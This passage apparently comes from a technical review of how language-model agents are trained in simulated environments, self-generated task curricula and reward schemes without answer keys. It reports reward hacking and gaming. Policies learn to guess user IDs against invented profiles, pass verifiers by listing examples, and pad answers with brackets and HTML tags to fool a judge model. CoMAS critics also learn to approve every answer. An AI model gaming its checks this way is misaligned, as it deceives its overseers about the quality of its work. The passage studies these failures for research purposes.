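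Li and colleagues also compared Simia directly with real software, using OfficeBench, which tests agents on office work with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simulated transcripts, trained it further with GRPO on tasks involving one application, and tested it on tasks involving two or three. Fine-tuning alone gave success rates of 57.8% with two applications and 27.3% with three. GRPO in the real OfficeBench raised these to 60.8% and 28.6%, and GRPO in the simulated version to 64.7% and 34.5%.

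Surprisingly, the simulator worked better than the real software, and a case study in the paper suggests that its error messages were the reason. The real software gives a short, fixed notice of failure, while the simulator returned an explanation that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, which let the agent correct its mistake. The evidence is thin, because nearly all the published scores are multiples of 1/51 for two applications and 1/55 for three, so the test sets probably had about 51 and 55 tasks, with a lead of two or three tasks in each. Li and colleagues did not compare the simulator with the real environment on τ²-bench, because the real environment also needs a simulated user.

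### How well language models keep track

A simulator can give a convincing reply and still update the world incorrectly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete state of an application, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and the resulting changes to the state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when nothing should have changed, but got it exactly right in only 10% to 23% of cases when something should have. No model exceeded 4% when five things had to change at once.

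The agent often can't see these errors. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states on calls with three or more changes came with an exactly correct reply. The baker would read that the shop had delivered its flour, while the simulator's record still showed an empty storeroom. The test was strict, since one wrong field meant failure, and the models answered without the extended reasoning that o4-mini uses in Simia. But Simia's simulator has to reconstruct the current state from the conversation, and these models received it in full.

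Training the simulator helps most in worlds with tight rules. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 40,000 ALFWorld transcripts, and it then predicted the next state exactly 99.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three examples in its prompt, did so 77% of the time. The researchers also let agents work inside the fine-tuned simulator and replayed their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as those of agents working there directly. In WebShop, an online store whose search results are much harder to predict, they succeeded 67% as often.

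### How a policy learns a simulator's mistake

In one exchange in the Simia paper, an airline agent looks up the profile for user ID nina_cho_7712. The simulator has no such profile, so it makes one up, with a date of birth, an address and a credit card. That ID may well be valid, but if the customer had given only her name and the agent had guessed the digits, a lookup in a real database would almost certainly find no such user. The simulator may supply a profile anyway, because its task is to write something plausible.

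The policy now attempts the task four times. In two rollouts it guesses the ID, receives an invented profile, changes the booking and gets a reward of 1. In the other two it asks the customer for her ID. One of these gets 1, and the other runs out of turns and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +0.58 and the failure has −1.73. The update pushes the policy towards guessing and away from asking, because the advantages of the two rollouts that asked sum to −1.15 (0.58 − 1.73).

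Against the real database, both guesses would fail. If the policy then gave up, the rewards would be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The rollout that asked and succeeded would get +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, so asking would gain a net 1.15 and guessing would lose about as much. The same four attempts would train opposite habits depending on whether the real database or a simulator produced one reply. A judge reading the simulated transcript would have little reason to object, because it would see a successful lookup followed by a correct change to the booking.

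A simulator can also reject actions that the real system would accept. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, acting as a simulator, invented two empty rooms in an emergency department, left the right specialist off a staff list, and refused a product return under a deadline it had worked out itself. Eight agents averaged 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator and 29.3% with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was the best of the 15 agents they tested. The comparison favours Gemini, because the researchers had used it to confirm that the tasks were solvable. But in training, such errors would penalise an agent for correct actions.

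### Which inventions do harm

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that a simulator does not need to reproduce the real world. An agent learning to use a weather service has to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and report the answer accurately. Whether it is really raining in Seattle makes little difference. This argument is persuasive for facts that do not affect which action is correct. The invented customer profile is different, because it makes a wrong action succeed. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) separates the two cases by counting a simulated reply as good enough if it leads the agent to the same decision as the real reply would.

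Several projects restrict what the simulator can make up. *SynthTools* (2025) has the model check a call's arguments before it writes any result, so that a faulty call produces an error. *Firefly* (2026) searches a store of recorded calls to real services. If the agent's call matches one of them in meaning, the agent receives the recorded output, and otherwise it receives an error. As a result, 78.9% of the replies that reach the agent are byte-for-byte copies of real ones, but a valid call can fail because no matching call was recorded. *ParaAgent* (2026) returns stored replies where it has them and answers other valid calls with a model fine-tuned on 241,949 real requests and responses. It also deliberately introduces network failures so that the agent learns to cope with them.

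Tool results should also be consistent between rollouts. If the same call returns a cheap flight in one rollout and no flight in another, identical behaviour can earn advantages of opposite sign. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) suggests giving the simulator a memory of earlier calls and replies, which it consults before answering a similar call. A database avoids the problem by starting every rollout from the same records.

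### Simulated users

Many tasks also need a user for the agent to serve, and a language model usually plays that role too, with a persona set by its prompt. In τ-bench, the prompt describes a customer's goal and constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* gives the simulated user private background information, which the agent can obtain only by asking. The user model then writes each message in character until the conversation ends.

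Researchers often assumed that simulated users behaved like real ones. In 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* still described direct comparisons as scarce. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported a large one, in which 451 people and 31 language models played the customers in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

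The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. The agent succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with simulators and 63.6% of the time with people. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. People also complained when the agent made a mistake, while simulators tended to change course politely. When asked to rate the service afterwards, GPT-5.1 gave overall scores higher than people's by 18% of the rating scale.

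Zhou and colleagues combine these differences into an index from 0 to 100. It averages four measures of conversational behaviour, one of how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one of how closely the ratings match. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A model trained on the book dialogue from *CoSER* scored 67.2, so being good at playing characters from novels does not make a model good at simulating customers.

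A persona prompt that the researchers based on their findings did not fix the problem either. When they tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some habits moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. That experiment was small. The study's human data are also limited, because the participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, and a person who stands to lose their own money may be less patient than someone following a script.

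The study measured only how simulators distort tests, but they probably also limit what a policy learns in training. A policy whose simulated customers always supply the order number has no reason to learn to ask for it, and if they never get angry, it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Similarly, if a language model plays the miller and agrees to any reasonable price, the baker can learn to place orders but won't learn much about bargaining.

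## How tasks are generated and kept at the right difficulty

GRPO gets no training signal from a task when every rollout receives the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. A training environment therefore needs tasks that the policy sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and new ones as the policy improves.

### Why a fixed task set stops teaching

If the policy completes a task with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group end the same way is

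$p^G + (1-p)^G$

If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group get the same result is less than 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 43% when $p$ is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99. Training raises $p$. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers keeps rising during training. The system discards every group with uniform results and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

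This filtering keeps the updates useful, but it requires more attempts as the policy's success rate $p$ on a task approaches 0 or 1. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ attempts on average, which is 3 when $p$ is 0.5, about 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering also removes hard tasks. If the policy completes a task 5% of the time, it fails eight attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time, so the filter usually discards the task.

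A fixed set of tasks rarely stops being useful for training entirely. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the share of prompts discarded levels off below 100% because the policy continues to get mixed results on some of them. Other tasks remain unsolved throughout training. In *GASP* (2026), Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 601 competition programming problems and found 146 that it never solved, even with 100 attempts at every saved checkpoint of several training runs.

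### The proposer-solver loop

A model can also write new tasks instead of filtering old ones. In a proposer-solver loop, one role invents tasks and the other attempts them, and a single model often plays both roles under different prompts. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that several later projects build on. Each of its tasks is a small Python puzzle made up of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples.

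A round of training on the first two kinds of puzzle goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier puzzles, with an instruction to write something different, and produces a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a banned package or gives different results on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the answer key.
3. The same model, now prompted as the solver, attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks the answers.
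4. A correct answer earns the solver 1. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. The training procedure updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

Suppose a program adds the two largest numbers in a list. Given the input [4, 9, 2], Python returns 13. If the solver must find an input that produces 13, it can answer [13, 0], because the checker runs the program on the answer and compares the outputs. For puzzles that ask for a program, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a short description. The solver sees half of the input-output pairs, and its program must also fit the hidden half, so memorising the visible examples doesn't work.

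Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though every training task was a code puzzle. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion weights and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

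The results were weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different model family. It gained 3.2 points and finished slightly below a version trained on human-curated mathematics problems. It also occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought during training, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". The loop removed the need for human-provided tasks, but the model's earlier training still strongly influenced what it learned.

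### How to reward a proposer

The simplest difficulty reward is one minus the solver's pass rate $p$. It is highest at a pass rate of 0, so a proposer trained on it would learn to write impossible tasks. Absolute Zero keeps this formula but gives no reward when every attempt fails. A common alternative, $p(1-p)$, is zero at pass rates of 0 and 1 and highest at one half.

| Solver's pass rate $p$ | $1-p$ | $1-p$, but 0 if every attempt fails | $p(1-p)$ |
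|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case for $p(1-p)$ comes from how much the solver can learn. If the baseline is the average reward $p$, a success has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure has an advantage of $-p$. The average squared advantage is then

$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$

*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the average squared size of the update is proportional to this quantity, up to constant factors. The argument is less exact for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, so a group with one success in four has the same average squared advantage as a group with two. Difficulty still affects the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. With eight rollouts, that chance is 99% at a pass rate of 0.5, 94% at 0.3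 and 57% at 0.1, so avoiding the extremes matters more than hitting exactly 0.5.

### Keeping out impossible and badly posed tasks

A pass rate of zero doesn't prove that a task is impossible, and a pass rate of one half doesn't prove that it is any good. If the answer to a question depends on an unrecorded coin toss, the solver will be right about half the time however much it trains. Under $p(1-p)$, that question earns the highest possible reward for ever. Developers therefore add gates, which are filters that decide which invented tasks may enter training. (A later section covers an experiment on gates and collapse.)

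The most dependable approach is to construct tasks that must have a solution. Absolute Zero does this by running the program to get the answer. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) starts from a working program, has the model introduce a bug, and then has the same model fix it. The original program is a known solution. A bug is valid only if the program still runs and fails at least one test, and the model gets a reward of −1 for introducing an invalid bug. If the bug is valid, the model attempts four repairs. Its reward for introducing the bug is +1 if the success rate falls in an intermediate band, and it gets a penalty if all the repairs succeed or all fail.

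Some systems have no answer key. R-Zero, a proposer-solver system for mathematics, treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct and keeps questions on which 30% to 70% of the answers agree with it. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) notes that heavy disagreement may mean that a question is hard or that it makes no sense. *CasePlay* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical training, where targeting intermediate difficulty can favour poor questions. Filtering by pass rate can't distinguish hard questions from poor ones, so the questions themselves need a separate check.

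### A judge for questions and answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, use a language model as a judge, which lets the loop cover general knowledge and everyday reasoning as well as code. One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, plays the proposer, the solver and the judge, and training updates all three roles together. The judge gives each question a quality score $Q$ and each answer a correctness score. The proposer's reward is

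$R = (Q + D + F)/3$

where $D$ is one minus the solver's average score and $F$ rewards correct formatting. Questions with a quality score below 0.7 don't enter the training pool.

The proposer still receives its reward for a question that the gate rejects. Suppose an unsolvable question scores 0.2 for quality, 1 for difficulty and 1 for format. Its reward is the average, 0.73. A clear question that the solver gets right 80% of the time might score 0.9 for quality, 0.2 for difficulty and 1 for format, which averages only 0.70. The gate would keep the unsolvable question away from the solver, but the proposer would still be trained to write more questions like it. *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by dropping the difficulty term whenever quality is below 0.7. The unsolvable question then earns the average of 0.2 and 1, which is 0.6, less than the clear question earns.

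Chen and colleagues tested the model on 22 benchmarks, where it averaged 55.3 before training. Training that started from 16 questions the model had generated raised the average to 58.5, compared with 57.7 for Absolute Zero. One reading test, SQuAD, accounted for about a fifth of that gain. A version that also had access to 967 questions from existing datasets, without their answers, reached 59.9. Removing the quality gate from this version cut the score to 56.2, the largest drop of any change they tried.

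The judge is rewarded only for using the right output format. It gets no training signal about whether its verdicts are correct, so a mistaken belief shared by all three roles could pass as a correct answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) makes the related point that tasks with no way to verify success have no reliable pass rate, so even their difficulty is unclear.

Tasks that help one model can be useless or harmful to another. Peng and colleagues later trained three models with Absolute Zero and with Multi-Agent Evolve, and the results were less encouraging. Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 47.6 to 49.6, and Multi-Agent Evolve raised it to 48.3. But Qwen3-4B-Base's average fell from 55.7 to 49.5 with Absolute Zero and to 54.4 with Multi-Agent Evolve. Peng and colleagues may have tuned these methods less carefully than their own, SAGE, but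 SAGE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average by only 0.2 points.

### Training an environment generator to hit a target

GenEnv applies the same idea to agents that use tools. It uses two models that start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion weights. One, the generator, writes tasks, including the available tools, the goal and a way to check the result, and the other attempts them. The generator chooses what the agent should practise next but does not simulate the tools' replies, unlike the environment models in the previous section.

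The generator writes several variations of a task, and the agent's success rate across them, $\hat p$, determines the generator's reward:

$R = e^{-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2}$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from one half. The generator then trains on those of its own tasks that had success rates between 0.4 and 0.6, with more weight on tasks that earned higher rewards. Unless $\beta$ is very large, all the tasks in that range have similar rewards, so the weighting probably affects training less than the filter does.

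A measured success rate is also noisy. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 50% and it makes ten attempts, the measured rate will fall outside the band about a third of the time. Guo and colleagues prove that the ranking of tasks becomes reliable as the number of attempts grows, but their guarantee is conservative. It requires about 490 attempts at each task to separate a 60% success rate from an 80% one with at most a 5% chance of error.

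The generator reached the target difficulty. The agent succeeded on 13.8% of generated tasks at first, and later its success rate mostly stayed between 40% and 60%. The agent's average answer also grew from 137 tokens to 204 by the sixth pass through training, which suggests that the tasks had become more complex.

Training raised the agent's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. Its score rose from 14.2 to 54.5 on ALFWorld, the text-based household environment, but only from 14.3 to 16.6 on TravelPlanner, which tests trip planning. The researchers split the ALFWorld tasks into single steps and scored each step separately, so 54.5 isn't the percentage of whole chores the agent completed. The agent also trained on ordinary tasks, so the generated tasks may not account for all of the improvement.

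Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of the generator. GenEnv scored 12.3% higher than a version whose generator kept writing new tasks but was never trained on the difficulty reward. It also reached a validation score of 0.458, against 0.438 for training on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, even though the fixed set had about 3.3 times as much synthetic data. Both results suggest that adjusting tasks to the agent helps more than adding tasks.

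### Generating whole games

A game needs no pass-rate target if the policy plays against a copy of itself, because the opponent improves at the same pace. But games are in short supply. SPIRAL, an earlier self-play project, used only three hand-written games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses language models to write more.

Every new game uses one of three templates, based on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a trading game. Each template contains fixed code that gives out rewards and controls what each player sees. One model, the designer, writes the rules of a new game in ordinary language. Another, the engineer, writes the functions that the template leaves open, such as those that determine which moves are legal and who has won. The engineer cannot change the reward code, so it cannot introduce errors there. If a test fails, the engineer receives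 the error and can try again a limited number of times.

Most of the checks run two versions of a game from the same random seed with the same moves. To test whether a card game leaks secrets, for example, the system changes the opponent's hidden cards and checks that the player's view stays the same. Another check uses a simple bot that tries to maximise its own score. It revealed a flaw in a trading game where random players traded often, but every available trade hurt one side, so sensible players would never trade.

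These tests can't show whether the code matches the designer's rules, so a model from a different family, Qwen3-32B, writes its own version from the same rules without seeing the original code. The system rejects the game if the two versions ever give different results. When Li and colleagues planted 30 faulty versions in the three original games, the checks caught all of them, and only this comparison caught the ones that declared the loser the winner. A final check rejects a game if its results match those of an earlier game on 60 random seeds. The designer proposed 80 games, and the final collection has 26 new ones plus the three originals. Changes to the board size, rules and wording turn these into 336 variants.

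Adding more games improved results mostly in the imitation stage before reinforcement learning, when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the recorded play of a larger model. The model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 60.6 with the three original games, and to 62.5 with the same amount of text from the larger collection. In another test, they kept the number of recorded games constant and increased the number of game families from 4 to 23, which raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

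Next, self-play reinforcement learning with SPIRAL's method improved the model trained on the original three games from 60.6 to 62.5, but the one trained on the larger collection only from 62.5 to 62.7. That method uses a running average reward for each variant and seat as a baseline, and with so many variants, each average rests on very few games. A new method that also estimates the baseline from similar games raised the score to 64.9. The larger collection therefore helped reinforcement learning only after the researchers changed how they calculated advantages. For Mistral-Nemo, imitating solutions to ordinary reasoning problems worked better than training on the larger game collection, with an average of 53.7 against 47.9.

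### When the tasks become too similar

A difficulty reward does not encourage the proposer to vary its tasks. If questions about trains leaving two stations produce the right pass rate, the proposer can keep writing them and change only the towns and speeds. The solver's improvement should eventually make these questions too easy, but the proposer can make them harder again by using longer numbers. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion", in which questions look different but exercise the same skills.

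Dineen and colleagues observed this in R-Zero, where most of the loss of variety came between the first and second rounds of training. Meanwhile, the four-billion-parameter model's average solver accuracy on the questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86, well above the 0.7 limit for useful questions. Even so, after five rounds this model's average on six mathematics benchmarks had risen from 30.1 to 38.3, while an eight-billion-parameter model's had risen only from 38.9 to 39.4.

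One way to keep the proposer from relying on a single template is to block a random selection of tokens each time it writes a batch, so that some of the words the template needs may be missing. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the larger model's score to 43.8 but cut the smaller one's to 36.5. The smaller model did better with 15% blocked, scoring 39.3. Much of the larger model's gain came from small competition tests, so the exact figure is uncertain.

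Other systems penalise repetition directly. *G-Zero* (2026) groups similar questions and subtracts more reward for questions in larger groups. Jana and colleagues reject a new task if its text and code are too close to an earlier one, and found that results varied much more between runs without this check. Source documents do not always prevent repetition. *CasePlay* reports that a proposer still returned to the same few points when working from detailed medical case reports.

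### Anchoring tasks to real ones

Variety alone doesn't make tasks relevant. Choi and colleagues found that ordinary self-play produced bugs that were increasingly hard to fix and increasingly unlike real ones. The tests could confirm that a program was broken, but not that the bug was one a programmer might introduce. The model's ability to repair realistic bugs improved at first and then declined, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

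Anchoring means tying the generated tasks to a set of real ones. Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs. They gave the generator extra reward if its change to the program resembled these bugs, and they sometimes had the fixer practise on them directly. The starting model, with seven billion weights, fixed 25.8% of the test bugs, and ordinary self-play raised this to 29.1%. Self-play reached 29.5% when they added only the practice on reference bugs, 30.9% when they added only the similarity reward, and 36.1% when they added both.

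Only half of those reference bugs came from people or had human edits. The rest were errors that language models had made while trying to write correct code. The biggest improvements were on these model-made bugs. On purely human bugs, the success rate rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of fewer than two bugs in a test of 127. A reference set of only human bugs led to a higher success rate on human bugs, 67.5%, but a lower one overall, 34.4%. Choi and colleagues also found that as few as 50 reference bugs improved the results.

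Jana and colleagues instead use the 146 unsolved programming problems as distant targets. The proposer first writes an easier version of one of them, which the system accepts if the solver passes 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer then writes a harder version of that task without seeing the original, and the system accepts it if the solver passes 10% to 50% of the time. One original problem concerns a man in iron armour who can't move once he is next to a magnet. The proposer turned it into finding the largest open area in a maze, and then into a similar task that allowed diagonal connections.

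On a separate set of 216 problems, the trained model solved 33.7% within 20 attempts. Absolute Zero's published model solved 31.2%, and training directly on the real problems gave 33.1%. Training on both the generated and real problems gave the best result, 34.5%. Across three training runs, the method also solved 11 of the 146 target problems at least once, though it often failed on them at the next check. The other methods solved none, but the researchers had chosen the targets because those methods had failed on them, so a fairer comparison would give each method fresh runs.

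Relying too heavily on existing questions can also hurt performance. In Multi-Agent Evolve, training with a proposer that always worked from an existing question gave an average score of 57.1, compared with 58.2 when the proposer wrote every question from scratch. The best average, 59.9, came from a proposer that did each about half the time.

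## Scoring an outcome when no answer key exists

Keeping tasks at a 50% pass rate requires a way to tell passes from failures. Running Python can check the answer to a code puzzle, but no program can determine whether a short story is good or an argument between flatmates was handled well. Such tasks need another source of reward, and the options differ mainly in how much of the score anyone can verify.

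### Four sources of reward

Suppose the baker in the market town has to write an advertisement for its shop. A verifier could check whether the text meets written conditions, such as being under 100 words and giving the right price. It always scores the same text the same way, but it misses any requirement its designers forgot to include. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that pass a verifier's check without doing the reasoning it was meant to test. For instance, a model asked for the general rule behind some labelled examples might just list the examples.

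The environment could instead reward whichever of two rival bakers sells more bread. A game result like this is as easy to check as a word count, but it measures success against particular opponents, and an opponent's blunder can decide it. It also gives the learner very little information. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games with hidden roles, with a reward of 1 if the player's side won and 0 otherwise. In Spyfall, where players question one another to find out who lacks a piece of information, the average reward was about 0.40 and the final reward about 0.50. The models learned some useful habits of accusing and voting, but these did not reliably make them better players.

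The other residents could also vote on the advertisement, or rate the baker privately as residents do in *Agentopia*. A program can count votes exactly, but the count only measures what the voters think. Residents that run on the same model probably overlook the same mistakes, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Rewarding agreement among a model's attempts carries the same risk.

The hardest option to check is a judge model like the one in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, which would read the advertisement and give it, say, 7 out of 10. The score measures how closely the advertisement resembles work the judge model rates highly, and the only way to check it is to ask people. A judge that agrees with people on one sample may not agree with them on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full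 set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time.

Training adds to the problem because it reinforces whatever the judge overrates. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model replaced the program that checked answers to school mathematics problems. Without safeguards, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on the test set peaked early, and the policy learned to add superfluous brackets and HTML tags. A stronger judge helps, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a policy with eight billion weights could still mislead GPT-4.1 after enough training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

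### SpyRL: a writing task with a hidden fact

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, add something checkable to a task that has no answer key. Their method, SpyRL, borrows from the party game Who Is the Spy? Five players write a story from the same prompt, but one of them, the spy, receives a copy with a continuous 20% of the text masked. All five then read the stories and vote on who the spy is, or abstain. The environment chose the spy, so it knows which votes are right. (The published instructions to the players describe a harsher game, in which the spy sees no prompt at all.)

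A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise, and the method standardises these rewards across the five voters, as GRPO does. A writer's reward depends on the votes it attracts. If $m_s$ is the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ the number for ordinary player $j$, and $\bar m$ the average for the four ordinary players, then

$r_s = -\beta(m_s - \bar m)$

$r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_s - \bar m) - \lambda(m_j - \bar m)$

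The constant $\beta$ weights the contest between the spy and everyone else, and $\lambda$ weights the contest among the ordinary players. If both are 1, and the spy gets three votes while two ordinary players get one each, the average $\bar m$ is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The two ordinary players with one vote get 0.125 each, and the two with none get 1.125 each. The five rewards sum to zero. An ordinary player therefore gains when the group catches the spy, and gains more if its own story raised no suspicion.

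In SpyRL, the spy usually loses, however well it writes, because it is missing part of the prompt. SpyRL therefore keeps a running average reward for each role and uses it as that role's baseline. If spies have been averaging −2, a reward of −2.5 becomes an advantage of only −0.5. Without these baselines, the update penalizes the spy's writing for losses caused by missing information. In a version trained on mathematics, removing them lowered the average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 50.4 to 37.5, below the 41.4 scored before training.

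Writers and voters also take turns learning. Training switches to the writers once voters identify the spy at least 90% of the time and rarely abstain, and switches back when the voters' error rate reaches 40% or half of them abstain. Updating both together lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, from 68.2% to 53.1%, while taking turns raised it to 79.5%. Early in training, the voters are poor at spotting the spy, so their votes give the writers misleading rewards.

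GPT-4o preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's stories to the untrained model's 81.3% of the time on WritingPrompts and 75.1% on WritingBench. Ten PhD students who ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts preferred the trained model's 80.0% and 85.0% of the time. Summaries also improved. But a version trained on mathematics wrote worse stories, which GPT-4o preferred to the untrained model's only 40.9% of the time.

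Wang and colleagues call the rewards "self-verifiable", which is accurate for the voters. But a writer's reward depends on opinion, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". The voters partly judge quality, because they are instructed to look for shallow, clumsy or unoriginal stories as well as stories that miss the prompt. The game's advantage is that a voter loses reward when it is wrong about the spy, whereas the judge in *Multi-Agent Evolve* is rewarded only for correct formatting.

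In 100 story-writing games and 100 summarising games, players who received more votes tended to produce work that GPT-4o ranked lower. This supports using votes as a reward, but the comparison pools spies with ordinary players. Spies would attract more votes and write worse stories even if votes were unrelated to writing quality among the players who had the full prompt.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on GPT-4o's scores against a list of criteria, which cost about $900 in fees. SpyRL's stories were roughly level with that copy's, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons on the two benchmarks. GPT-4o was again the evaluator and may have favoured the copy trained on its own scores. The game therefore seems to be a cheap substitute for a strong judge, but not clearly a better one.

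The evidence that the spy itself matters comes from tests on mathematics. The full method reached 79.5% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% without a spy and 72.3% with voters that never learned. A similar test on stories would show whether the spy matters as much where no answer key exists.

### CoMAS: critics who profit from mistakes

Votes in SpyRL are about who wrote something. In *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), agents argue about whether an answer is right, and the outcome of the argument determines the reward. *CoMAS* trained four agents on 2,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science. The agents began as copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with its own weights.

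Each question gets eight rounds of discussion. In every round, a randomly chosen agent proposes a solution, another random draw picks a critic to look for mistakes, and a third picks a scorer, who reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. A 3 means that the solution is correct and the criticism fails, a 2 that the critic found only minor flaws, and a 1 that the critic found a fatal error. For a score $\tau$, the rewards are

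$r_{\text{solver}} = (\tau - 1)/2, \quad r_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r_{\text{solver}}$

A score of 3 therefore gives the solver 1 and the critic 0, and a score of 2 gives them 0.5 each. The scorer gets 0 for a readable score and −1 for an unreadable one, so its reward doesn't depend on which side it favours or whether its score is right.

The paper includes a discussion in which a wrong answer earned twice the reward of a right one. The question asks for the length of a copper wire, which is about 5,000 centimetres. One solution gave 5,000, but the critic quibbled over rounding and the scorer gave it a 2. A later solution miscalculated the wire's cross-section and arrived at 4,840. The critic missed this error and proposed an absurd 2.38 centimetres instead, so the scorer dismissed the criticism and awarded a 3.

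Xue and colleagues also compared the rewards with a verifier's verdicts. The share of solutions marked correct by the rewards that were actually correct rose from 39.5% at the start to 50.1% after 30 training steps, while the agents' accuracy on validation questions rose from 38.4% to 45.8%. This parallel rise is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the rewards were becoming more accurate. The share of approved solutions that are correct would also rise if the solvers improved while the scorer approved solutions at random.

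Still, the agents improved by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on each of seven benchmarks when working alone. The largest gain was on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 72.4% in AutoGen, a setup in which several agents work on a problem together. But the untrained model scored 84.0% on the same test when working alone, so the training mostly recovered accuracy that the model had lost by working in a group.

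Xue and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time:

- Without critics, agents scored solutions directly. The average reward started at about 0.8 and then fell, as the agents became stricter and stricter scorers.
- Without scorers, each critic declared the solution right or wrong. The solver's reward was the share of critics in favour, and critics earned reward for agreeing with one another. The average reward climbed towards 1.0, because the agents learned to approve everything.

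In one discussion from the version without scorers, a solver answered 0.95 volts when the correct answer was about 16 millionths of a volt. Both critics approved the answer, although one began by saying there was a calculation error. Agreeing had become the easiest way for all the agents to earn the maximum reward. This doesn't work in the full design, because a critic that approves a solution gives the reward to the solver.

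The paper describes this as preventing "training collapse". The term fits the rewards, but it is strong for the agents' abilities, which mostly failed to improve when either critics or scorers were removed. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, an agent working alone scored 54.2% before training, 53.4% after training without critics, 54.1% without scorers and 55.7% with the full design.

The paper also reports better results with four agents than with one agent playing every part. But the number of rounds grew with the number of agents, and the four-agent version produced 16 times as many training samples, so the improvement may have little to do with having more points of view.

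### Sotopia-RL: dividing a score among remarks

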